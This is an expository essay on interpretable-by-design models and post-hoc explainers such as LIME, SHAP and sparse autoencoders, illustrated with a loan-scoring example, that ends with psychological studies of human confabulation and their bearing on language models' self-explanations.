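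One repair, in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), is to show several patches for each prototype, and accuracy stays comparable. Nauta and colleagues add text about the colours, shapes or textures that mattered, in effect explaining the explanation. Prototypes have since been used in language models. PRISM (2026), by Ley and colleagues, computes each prediction from a sparse mixture of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

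### Named concepts in a language model

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that was designed to have explanations built in from the start of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues want its users to be able to ask which parts of the input affected an output, which ideas inside the model contributed to it, and which training texts resemble it.

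They argue that methods applied to an ordinary trained network can't guarantee answers to these questions, though they accept that each method can succeed in principle. A probe may detect self-employment in a network's internal numbers even if the output does not depend on that information. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers into a long list of candidate features, produce different lists from different random starting points. Two equally accurate networks can also yield contradictory explanations of the same input, so even a faithful explanation describes only the network that training happened to produce. They trace these problems to a training process that rewards only prediction.

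Their own definition of inherent interpretability sets five conditions:

- the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output;
- the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes those variables or the input;
- training has prepared the model for changes of that kind;
- the human-readable description of each variable is accurate;
- the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

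To meet these conditions, they put a concept module just before the model's last layer. By then the main network has turned the text into a vector *h*, and the module rewrites *h* as a sum:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, combines vectors for about 33,700 named concepts, such as topics and tones. The second, $\hat u$, combines vectors for roughly three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned itself. The third, ε, is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of three corresponding parts.

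The split is exact because ε is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts, so the sum would equal *h* even if the concept vectors were random. Madsen and colleagues recognize that a large remainder would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They therefore use penalties and randomly delete the remainder during training to make the model rely more on the concepts. They kept ε because removing it altogether reduced the model's ability too much.

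They report that the concepts account for 0.876 of the output after the second stage of training, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 2 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 0.875, although named concepts contributed only a quarter of the total. They also describe how a variable labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender, so the names may be incomplete. This is leakage in a new setting. To limit it, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during the first stage of training, but phased this out in the second. None of their four interpretability measures is a leakage score.

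The answers about inputs and training texts also have gaps. Madsen and colleagues could measure a word's importance by masking it and comparing the outputs, since training prepared the model for masked words. Instead they use integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a series of steps from the mask's vector to the word's vector. The model was trained on both ends of that path, but the points in between match no word or mask. To find similar training texts, they use a small network to translate Steerling's vectors into the format of a different company's embedding model, then search an index built with that model. By their own criterion, such a search is guaranteed to reflect the model only if the encoder used for the search also feeds the model's predictions.

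Tests of control gave mixed results. After the first stage of training, the researchers tried to make the model write about a concept by adding that concept's vector to its internal numbers. This scored 1.020 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency from 0 to 2, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.156. Rarer concepts did worst, and roughly a third never became active at any strength tried. The first stage of training had not included such additions, and after training that did, the score rose to 1.148.

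It is hard to tell how much building in interpretability reduces a model's ability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent across seven benchmarks, while six comparison models had a mean of 57.8. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, against a mean of 45.4 for five models. The comparison models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so interpretability may not account for the whole gap. A better test compared smaller models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes a small loss in ability that stays the same as models grow. However, the module made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this handicaps the small models and makes improvement with scale look steeper.

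### Circuits small enough to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network simpler. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of a language model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so a unit that would normally take input from a thousand internal channels took input from about one.

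They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (part of the network) that could still do the job with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall training loss. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

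The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Attention is part of a readable explanation here because the researchers can also read its inputs.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model, with nothing frozen, made those mistakes, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted an unexpected failure, which is better evidence for it than a tidy diagram.

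These explanations are post hoc in timing, since people pruned and interpreted the circuits after training. This took about a day of a researcher's work for each of three tasks, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues chose because they looked simple. They also say that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect them to reach the frontier. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two, and used it to alter the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark. With this method, though, people interpret the sparse model to understand the ordinary one.

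*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. Its claim that a large share of all weights are interpretable also counts the zeros, which are trivial to explain.

### What feeds the readable part

Apart from the side branch and the sparse circuits, these designs share a structure:

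$$y = p(q(x))$$

People can follow *p* but not *q*. *p* might be a weighted sum, a comparison of similarity scores or a classifier that receives only a few pixels, while *q* is the network that produces the weights, similarities, concepts or selections. In Steerling-8B, *q* includes the entire main network, and the exact split applies only to the layer after it. The guarantee covers *p* but does not cover what *q* put into the explanation.

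How much information *q* can hide in an explanation depends on how many different values the explanation can take. Two ratings between 0 and 1 with two decimals have 101² = 10,201 possible combinations, and a choice of one pixel out of 784 has 784. Encoding a decision to approve or refuse a loan takes only two. There is therefore nearly always enough room for a code, but training must also reward its use. This happens when an honest explanation holds too little information for accurate predictions, as with the two concepts about digits. Adding concepts reduces the reward for using a code but makes the explanation longer, and Steerling-8B still needed unnamed concepts and a remainder after its developers had supplied tens of thousands of named ones.

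A short points table has no *q*. The five-line table for predicting arrests that Rudin reproduced takes its inputs directly from a person's age and record, so its guarantee covers the calculation from those facts to the score. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) lists sparsity and simulatability (a person's ability to work through the whole calculation) among the forms of interpretability that belong to a model itself. Small decision trees have both. A tree also shows which feature decides each branch, so a tree for heart patients that branched on troponin would show that it did.

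Even this guarantee doesn't cover how the inputs were produced. If one line of a bank's table adds points for a score bought from another company, the table depends on an unreadable program, and the bank has a bottleneck again. The approach also would not suit photographs, because a table with a line for each of thousands of pixels would be too long to read.

Defenders of the partly readable designs reasonably reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. Madsen and colleagues say that inherent interpretability is a targeted guarantee and does not make the whole model understandable. In a strict bottleneck, a loan officer who doubts a refusal knows that any error must be in the ratings or in a simple formula, and can work out exactly how the formula would treat a corrected rating. LIME can't give the officer the same assurance, because its formula only approximates the scorer.

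Leakage reduces the value of that guarantee. If a debt rating of 0.81 meant "high debt and likely to default", an officer who corrects it to 0.20 also deletes the information about default, and the new score may be worse than the old one. The guarantee is therefore most useful when someone can check what enters the last step. An officer can check a debt rating against bank statements, but has nothing to check the activation of an unnamed concept against.

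## Can a separate explainer tell the truth about a model?

A bank that already has an accurate scorer nobody can interpret may not want to rebuild it around ratings or prototypes. It can leave the scorer unchanged and attach an explainer. Critics object that an attached explainer only approximates the scorer and may amount to an excuse for it. Whether they are right depends on how the explainer computes its numbers.

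### How LIME builds a surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain single predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. LIME first describes the input as a list of components that it can switch on or off. In a text the components are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out to switch them off. For a loan application, switching a component off could mean replacing the applicant's figure with a typical applicant's.

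LIME then switches components off at random, runs the predictor *f* on each altered input, and records the outputs. Finally, it fits a simple formula *g* to those outputs, choosing the *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here *z* is an altered input and *z′* is its list of ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance *D* from the original input grows, so the fit of *g* matters most near that input. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make *g* a weighted sum and set Ω to infinity if *g* uses more than *K* components. Finding the best *K* components exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. Using 5,000 altered inputs, LIME explained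 one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

Suppose a refused applicant has heavy debt and several late payments, and *f* gives a risk of 80. The table shows all four combinations of keeping or replacing these two figures, and each replacement halves a combination's weight.

| Debt | Late payments | Weight | Risk from *f* | Risk from *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
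| Applicant's own | Applicant's own | 1 | 80 | 78 |
| Applicant's own | Typical | 1/2 | 42 | 46 |
| Typical | Applicant's own | 1/2 | 50 | 54 |
| Typical | Typical | 1/4 | 30 | 22 |

The best-fitting formula is *g* = 22 + 24 × debt + 32 × late payments, so the explanation lists late payments at +32 and debt at +24. But *g* can't match *f* exactly. In *f*, debt alone adds 12 points to the typical risk of 30 and late payments alone add 20, yet together they add 50. Because *g* adds a fixed amount for each factor, it can't represent the extra 18 points that *f* adds when both are present.

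If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 52, *g* also gets a decision wrong. With typical debt this applicant would have a risk of 50 and pass, but *g* gives a risk of 54. If *K* is set to 1, LIME keeps only late payments, and debt disappears from the explanation even though replacing it with a typical value would have reversed the refusal.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge such limits. If a predictor labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. If *f* curves sharply even near the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring how closely *g* matches *f* on the altered inputs and showing users the result.

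They also call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant samples get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling step creates uncertainty that users should not overlook. The loan example avoids this problem because it has only four combinations. With thirty components, there would be about a billion combinations, and LIME would try a few thousand of them.

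### Explainers that build no second model

Other explainers query *f* or compute its gradients without fitting anything. Occlusion, for example, replaces one detail and subtracts the new output from the old one. The Shapley calculation averages such differences over every order of replacement. The three methods give different numbers for the same applicant.

| Explainer | Debt | Late payments | Total |
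|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Shapley | 21 | 29 | 50 |

None of these figures is a mistake. Replacing the debt lowers the risk by 30 if the late payments stay, and by 12 if the late payments have already been replaced with typical ones. Occlusion gives 30. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 21. LIME's 24 is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the 30 because that comparison is closer to the real application.

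The weights from LIME's second model are therefore not made up, since in this example *f* fully determines them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cite a result by Han and colleagues that many local explainers can be understood as approximating the predictor near one input. But people can misread the numbers. "Debt: +24" is true as an average, but false if the applicant reads it as the amount by which paying off the debt would have lowered the risk. People can also run the surrogate *g* as a predictor and wrongly assume that *f* works the same way.

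### The rationalization objection and Rudin's dilemma

Fleisher reconstructs the case against surrogates as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It represents the original imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

If all three are true, surrogates do not provide significant understanding. Fleisher made this conclusion weaker than the one the critics draw, to make the objection easier to defend. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, called explainable AI "fool's gold" that leaves people with a false impression of understanding.

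Rudin describes how a surrogate can imitate a model well and still mislead. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race, so a surrogate could imitate such a program fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." Rudin thinks something like this happened when ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program used in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

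That example counts against only some surrogates. In records of real people, race, age and criminal history are correlated, so a formula can use one in place of another. LIME alters the components independently and runs the predictor again. If the predictor ignores a component, altering it doesn't change the prediction, and with enough samples the component's weight in LIME's explanation will be close to zero.

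Rudin argues more generally that an explanation that differs from the original model is wrong somewhere, while one that matches it everywhere is the same model for practical purposes and makes the black box unnecessary. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and that people who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of the explanations.

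The dilemma depends on the assumption that an explanation has to be a substitute for the model, but an explanation can be true without being one. The decision tree's counterfactual was exactly true although it wasn't a copy of the tree, and "Replacing the debt alone would have lowered the risk from 80 to 50" is true of *f* in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept the assumption for complete faithfulness. They say such faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation is a complete description of the model, so they claim only that LIME is faithful near one input.

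The 90 per cent argument also depends on whether people can check *g* against *f*. The bank still has *f*, so it can compare the two on this applicant and on any altered application, and it would find that *g* is wrong about the version with typical debt. A refused applicant who receives only the printed list cannot make this comparison, so Rudin's worry fully applies to them.

### Surrogates as idealized models

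Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that have the same two features. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. Game theorists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both models help people understand what they describe, despite being false in these respects.

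Páez had already argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a device for understanding a black box need not represent it truthfully. Because an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, Páez wanted the field to aim for understanding instead. Fleisher keeps the word "explanation" and asks what separates a useful idealization from an error.

Fleisher argues that an idealization can help in three ways. It can make a model simple enough to grasp. It can flag something as irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value, as the ideal gas law does when it sets the attraction between molecules to zero. It can also leave out things that do matter, so that people can concentrate on one pattern. On Fleisher's account, LIME does all three, because it produces a short sum, gives zero weight to unimportant details, and ignores the effects of large changes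 that an applicant is unlikely to make. These features are only evidence of a good idealization, and the idealized model must also pass ordinary scientific tests, such as making accurate predictions.

A reader can't tell what a weight of zero means. The detail might have no effect, or it might have an effect only if it changes a lot. LIME might also have left it out to keep the list short, as it did with debt in the loan example when *K* was 1, even though debt mattered enough to reverse the decision. A physicist knows roughly at what pressures the gas law fails, but someone reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where the explanation fails.

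Fleisher's reply therefore defeats the third premise as a general claim, since a model can be different, imperfect and still illuminating. Defending a particular surrogate also requires showing that it predicts *f* well for the changes that matter and that its users know its limits. Fleisher concedes that many current methods may fall short. LIME and SHAP, for example, often disagree about which details mattered most. Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for people who are owed a justification. If a bank tells an applicant that low income was the reason, low income must have driven the decision.

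There is also direct evidence that surrogates can do more than give plausible-sounding reasons for a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of new posts correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A method that only gave plausible-sounding reasons would have picked out words about religion.

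### The medical defence

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations in medicine don't replicate a system's reasoning, but argue that doctors can benefit from them anyway. The study of radiologists they rely on found an overall gain in accuracy, and also found that with saliency masks the experts were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In a study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

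This defence requires evidence that a given explainer helps a given group of users, but not that the explainer is faithful. Hatherley and colleagues report that the evidence is mixed. Jesus and colleagues found cases where people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no content produced similar levels of trust to real ones, so increased trust is poor evidence that an explanation is good. The radiology result is better evidence, because reassurance alone would have made doctors follow the wrong predictions as well as the right ones.

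Hatherley and colleagues also think explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially when hospitals combine them with information about how developers built and tested the system. They note that a good justification need not be the actual reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a technical improvement out of fear for their own role but cites the budget. Lack of money may be a good justification. But they add, following Babic and colleagues, that such a justification can't reliably guide anyone's actions, because the manager would still refuse if money became available.

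The same problem limits how well their defence applies outside medicine. A radiologist can look at the scan again and judge it independently, so a suggestive explanation may be enough. But a loan applicant who spends a year paying off debt because of the reason they were given needs that reason to describe the scoring model accurately.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a network to predict something, such as a disease or an earthquake, and then explain the network in the hope of learning how the thing it predicts works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify conclusions about how the disease or earthquake works, however good both become.

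Their argument rests on the fact that tests of reliability and faithfulness don't involve the causes or mechanisms that produced the outcomes. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Suppose a credit-scoring model predicts default almost perfectly, and an exact explanation shows that it relies on late payments. Losing a job might cause both the late payments and the default, in which case a payment holiday would improve the applicant's record without making default less likely.

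The two small networks described earlier both computed risk as debt minus the average, one directly and the other with separate units for high and low debt. Even if that formula predicted risk perfectly, making both networks equally reliable, each would have a different faithful explanation. Nothing in either network would show which explanation, if either, matched the way debt leads to default.

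Oh and Jin do not object to using a reliable model for prediction. They also allow that an explained model can suggest how something might work, rather than how it does work. But even a suggestion worth pursuing needs outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from similar systems that scientists already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh had earlier defended post hoc methods as a source of scientific understanding if researchers validated them empirically. The later paper doesn't contradict that condition, but it treats the validation as much more important than the explainer.

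This argument doesn't depend on the explainer being separate from the model. Rudin's five-line table for predicting arrests shows exactly how its totals are calculated, but it doesn't show that being 18 to 24 causes anyone to be arrested. The argument gives good reason for caution about inferring causes from any predictive model, but it doesn't favour built-in explanations over attached ones. It is also compatible with Fleisher's argument, because Fleisher claims that a surrogate helps people understand the black box, not the borrowers or bats that the black box makes predictions about.

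### Do explainers work backwards from the output?

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tried to measure rationalization. They use the term "explanatory inversion" for the degree to which an explainer relies on a model's output instead of on the relationship between input and output. Their inversion score combines two quantities:

$$IS = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

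*R* measures how closely changes in an explanation track changes in the output. *F* is meant to measure faithfulness. For each input it is

$$F = \frac{\sum_j a_j\,|f(x) - f(x^{-j})|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

where $a_j$ is the importance that the explainer gives to feature *j*, and $x^{-j}$ is the input with that feature altered or masked. The score runs from 0, the ideal, to 1.

They trained models on artificial data, then added a misleading clue to the test cases only. In the numerical data, a feature that had been irrelevant during training now tracked the right answer. In pictures of circles and squares, a bright pixel appeared in the corner whenever the shape was a square. Since the models hadn't learned to use these clues, a good explainer should ignore them. The table gives inversion scores, in per cent, for one neural network on each task.

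| Explainer | Numbers | Numbers with clue | Pictures | Pictures with clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26.8 | 43.6 | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| SHAP | 25.7 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 27.6 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 54.4 |
| Occlusion | 26.5 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 58.4 |

Fitting a second model does not seem to be the source of the trouble, because LIME, which fits one, did not consistently stand out from the other explainers. It had the highest score on the original pictures, but all four explainers scored almost the same on the numerical data. When Tan and colleagues added a misleading word to short texts, LIME's score rose only from 58.0 to 58.5, while SHAP's rose from 60.9 to 70.8.

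However, the score may not measure rationalization. *F* depends on how much the output changes, as well as on how accurate the explanation is. Suppose altering any one feature changes the output by 0.1, and an explainer correctly gives each feature an importance of 0.1. *F* is then only 0.1, and the inversion score is at least 0.64, even though the explanation is correct.

The rise after adding the clue is also hard to interpret. If a model ignores a feature, masking that feature changes nothing, so its occlusion value is zero. Yet occlusion's score on the numerical data rose by 16 points. The network may have responded to the altered feature, in which case an explainer would be right to give it some importance. Otherwise, the score must have risen for some reason other than the explainer crediting an unused clue.

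Tan and colleagues also propose a repair that makes small changes to the input and reduces the importance of any feature whose value is unstable. It lowered LIME's score for the numerical network from 26.8 to 17.8. The 1.8 per cent in their summary is the average reduction in how much the clue raised the score. For LIME on pictures, however, the clue's effect grew from 8.3 to 9.9 points.

### Explanations that are true but uninformative

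An explanation can be true but uninformative. Rudin reproduces two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why it classified the photograph as a husky.

Günther and colleagues formalize this complaint. They represent everything the recipient already knows about the predictor as a class of possible functions. For example, the applicant may know only that the bank uses some decision tree. Learning the score rules out every tree that would have given a different one, and the explanation may then rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it also narrows down how the remaining functions could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

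This requirement is weak, because learning something about a tiny region around the applicant is enough, but common explainers still fail it when the class is rich. Suppose the applicant learns that the risk rises by 2 points per extra $1,000 of debt, and knows only that *f* is differentiable. For any finite list of other applications and any scores on them, some differentiable function produces those scores and, with a small bend at this applicant's position, also has the reported slope there. The applicant therefore cannot conclude anything about anyone else with certainty, even though the reported slope is correct.

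| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the predictor is | Informative if the recipient also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable | Its slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual found by a search | A decision tree | The tree's depth is limited |

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. However, a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for trees of any depth, because every application closer to the original than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the original. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods don't provide this guarantee. They treat LIME as a variant of the gradient and don't prove a separate theorem about it.

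Their informal conjecture is that a predictor can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. This resembles Rudin's dilemma, but it also covers explanations that are exactly true and require no second model. It also suggests a milder remedy: the bank could keep its scorer and publish a limit on how fast the risk can change. If the risk can't move by more than 1 point per percentage point of debt, and a counterfactual application passes by 3 points, then nearby applications with up to 3 percentage points more debt also pass. The bank would have to prove that limit, which may be hard for a large network.

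The definition counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who believes that scorers rarely have sharp bends could still draw probable conclusions from a slope, but Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to later work. They regard uninformative explanations as acceptable for finding bugs but not for high-risk uses where people expect to rely on them. The negative results hold even when the supplier of the explanations is honest, and a dishonest supplier can also mislead explainers.

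### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

Mechanistic interpretability is the hardest case to classify, because its explainers are fitted after training but describe what happens inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal numbers *h* from one layer. It converts *h* into a long list of values $a_i$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

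$$\hat h = b + \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, *b* is a constant, and *S* is a penalty that grows as more values are active. People then look at the inputs that activate an entry and name it, for example, "heavy debt". Researchers extend this idea with a replacement model, in which they train readable components to imitate whole parts of the network and run them in place of the originals.

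A sparse autoencoder minimises the same kind of quantity as LIME, an imitation error plus a complexity penalty. It is therefore also a surrogate, but for one layer's activations rather than the predictor's outputs. A replacement model is a surrogate in the full sense whenever people read it in place of the original network.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think these methods can do better than LIME. They hold that a network that has learned to generalise contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations, which researchers can extract rather than invent. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match, layer by layer. LIME can have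 only behavioural faithfulness, because its weighted sum has no intermediate steps to compare.

Páez had argued nearly the opposite, that people can't trace a deep network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply in effect that researchers know every weight exactly and can alter any internal number, which no biologist can do with a cell. OpenAI's sparse circuits, described earlier, support this reply on simple tasks, since researchers used one circuit to predict correctly that the model would miscount brackets in long lists.

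A form of Rudin's dilemma applies here too. A complete copy of the network would match every intermediate step and so have perfect explanatory faithfulness, but nobody would understand it. A readable explanation has to leave something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and endorse the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that people have to choose how to measure precision.

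That choice makes a large difference for sparse autoencoders. Suppose *h* is the pair (10, 1) and the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$ is (10, 0). The squared error is only about 1 per cent of the squared length of *h*. But if the next layer ignores the first number and multiplies the second by 30, replacing *h* with $\hat h$ changes the output from 30 to 0. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured what the network uses. A better check is to put $\hat h$ into the network in place of *h* and measure how much the outputs change.

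Even a good result on that check would leave the names of the entries unconfirmed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that internal numbers represent something. Applied to an entry named "heavy debt", they require that:

- the entry's value carries information about whether the applicant has heavy debt;
- erasing that information makes the scorer perform worse;
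- inserting it for an applicant with little debt makes the scorer treat that applicant as heavily indebted.

A probe can establish only the first condition. The other two require interventions on the original network, which most clearly distinguish a sparse autoencoder from LIME. LIME's weight of 24 for debt doesn't correspond to any part of the scorer that a researcher could alter. OpenAI's researchers passed a test of the third condition by using a sparse model, linked to an ordinary one by trained translators, to change which quotation mark the ordinary model wrote. As with the roundworm's neuron, the inserted values have to stay within the range that real inputs produce, or the network may respond in ways it otherwise never would.

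An intervention can confirm that one entry plays the role its name suggests without confirming that the whole list is right. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different lists, as the developers of Steerling-8B objected. If a network contains a single explanation of its behaviour, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, these lists can't all be complete and correct statements of it. They themselves stress that the method has built-in assumptions. It assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition, and some versions also assume that a feature with a small value is unimportant. If the network stores something in another way, the autoencoder will split it across several entries or leave it in the error.

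A claim from a replacement model is best treated as a hypothesis about the original network. It is no better supported than a claim from LIME until someone alters the corresponding part of the original network and gets the predicted result. After that, the fact that the explainer was trained separately and later is no longer a reason to doubt that particular claim.

The error, $h - \hat h$, is harder to judge. It may be noise or a part of the computation that nobody has named. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that a network relies on but people could never understand. They conjecture that few or none of these are vital to how networks behave, and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed otherwise. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true.

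## Is it post hoc when a person or a language model explains itself?

An attached explainer works on a predictor from outside, by querying it or reading its weights. People seem better placed to explain their own choices because they made them, and a language model that gives reasons after answering a question seems to be in the same position. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people have this advantage, and researchers now run very similar experiments on language models.

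### Stockings, faces and a shovel

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When an interviewer suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

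Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the process behind a choice, so they work out a reason from general ideas about what makes stockings good. They also described a more direct test, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which 128 people read about a woman applying for a job. The experimenters varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview, and the readers rated how much each detail had affected their judgments of her. Other people, who had not read about her, guessed how much such details would affect someone. Their guesses were nearly the same as the readers' own reports, and for most of the judgments neither matched the details' actual effects.

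Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that people in the stockings study may have inspected the row in order and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. If so, the order of inspection decided which pair they chose, and they could reasonably deny that its position did. But they would still be wrong to say they chose a pair for its better quality, since all four pairs were the same.

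Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. Each of 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent if we include those they later said they had suspected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The reasons people gave for swapped faces were about as specific and confident as their reasons for real choices.

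Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient, P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. P.S. pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. When asked about the shovel, P.S. said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga later called the process that produces such explanations "the interpreter".

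The speaking half of P.S.'s brain was like an explainer that receives a scorer's output but none of its internal numbers. But P.S. is a single case, and in most people the two halves of the brain are connected. The swapped photographs are better evidence about ordinary people, but they show only that people can give fluent reasons without access to the cause, not that they always do. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people report the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and seems plausible.

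### A late reason can be the real one

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for an action is a cause of it. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and explains the next day that there were too many late payments. If concern about late payments produced the refusal, the explanation is true, however late it comes. If the officer knew about the payments but refused because of the applicant's accent, the explanation is false, even though the officer had a good reason to refuse at the time. On Davidson's view, saying that someone acted "because" of a reason claims that the reason caused the action as well as that it fits the action. The officer's explanation can show that the reason fits the refusal, but not that it caused the refusal.

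Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that some reasons are useful even though they did not cause the action. People often act from habit, instinct or social convention, which can contain useful information that nobody has put into words. When people invent beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they convert some of that information into a form they can reason with. For example, an officer might have learned from colleagues to refuse people who have just opened several accounts, and only afterwards conclude that such people are short of cash. That conclusion did not cause the refusal, but it may be correct, and the officer can now check it and apply it to new cases. Johansson's group later found evidence that people do adopt such reasons. Participants who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it when they chose again.

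Cushman's defence does not help the refused applicant, who needs the actual cause to know what to change. The benefit also depends on the reason changing later behaviour. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an explanation can affect the rest of one conversation but not the model's decision about the next applicant.

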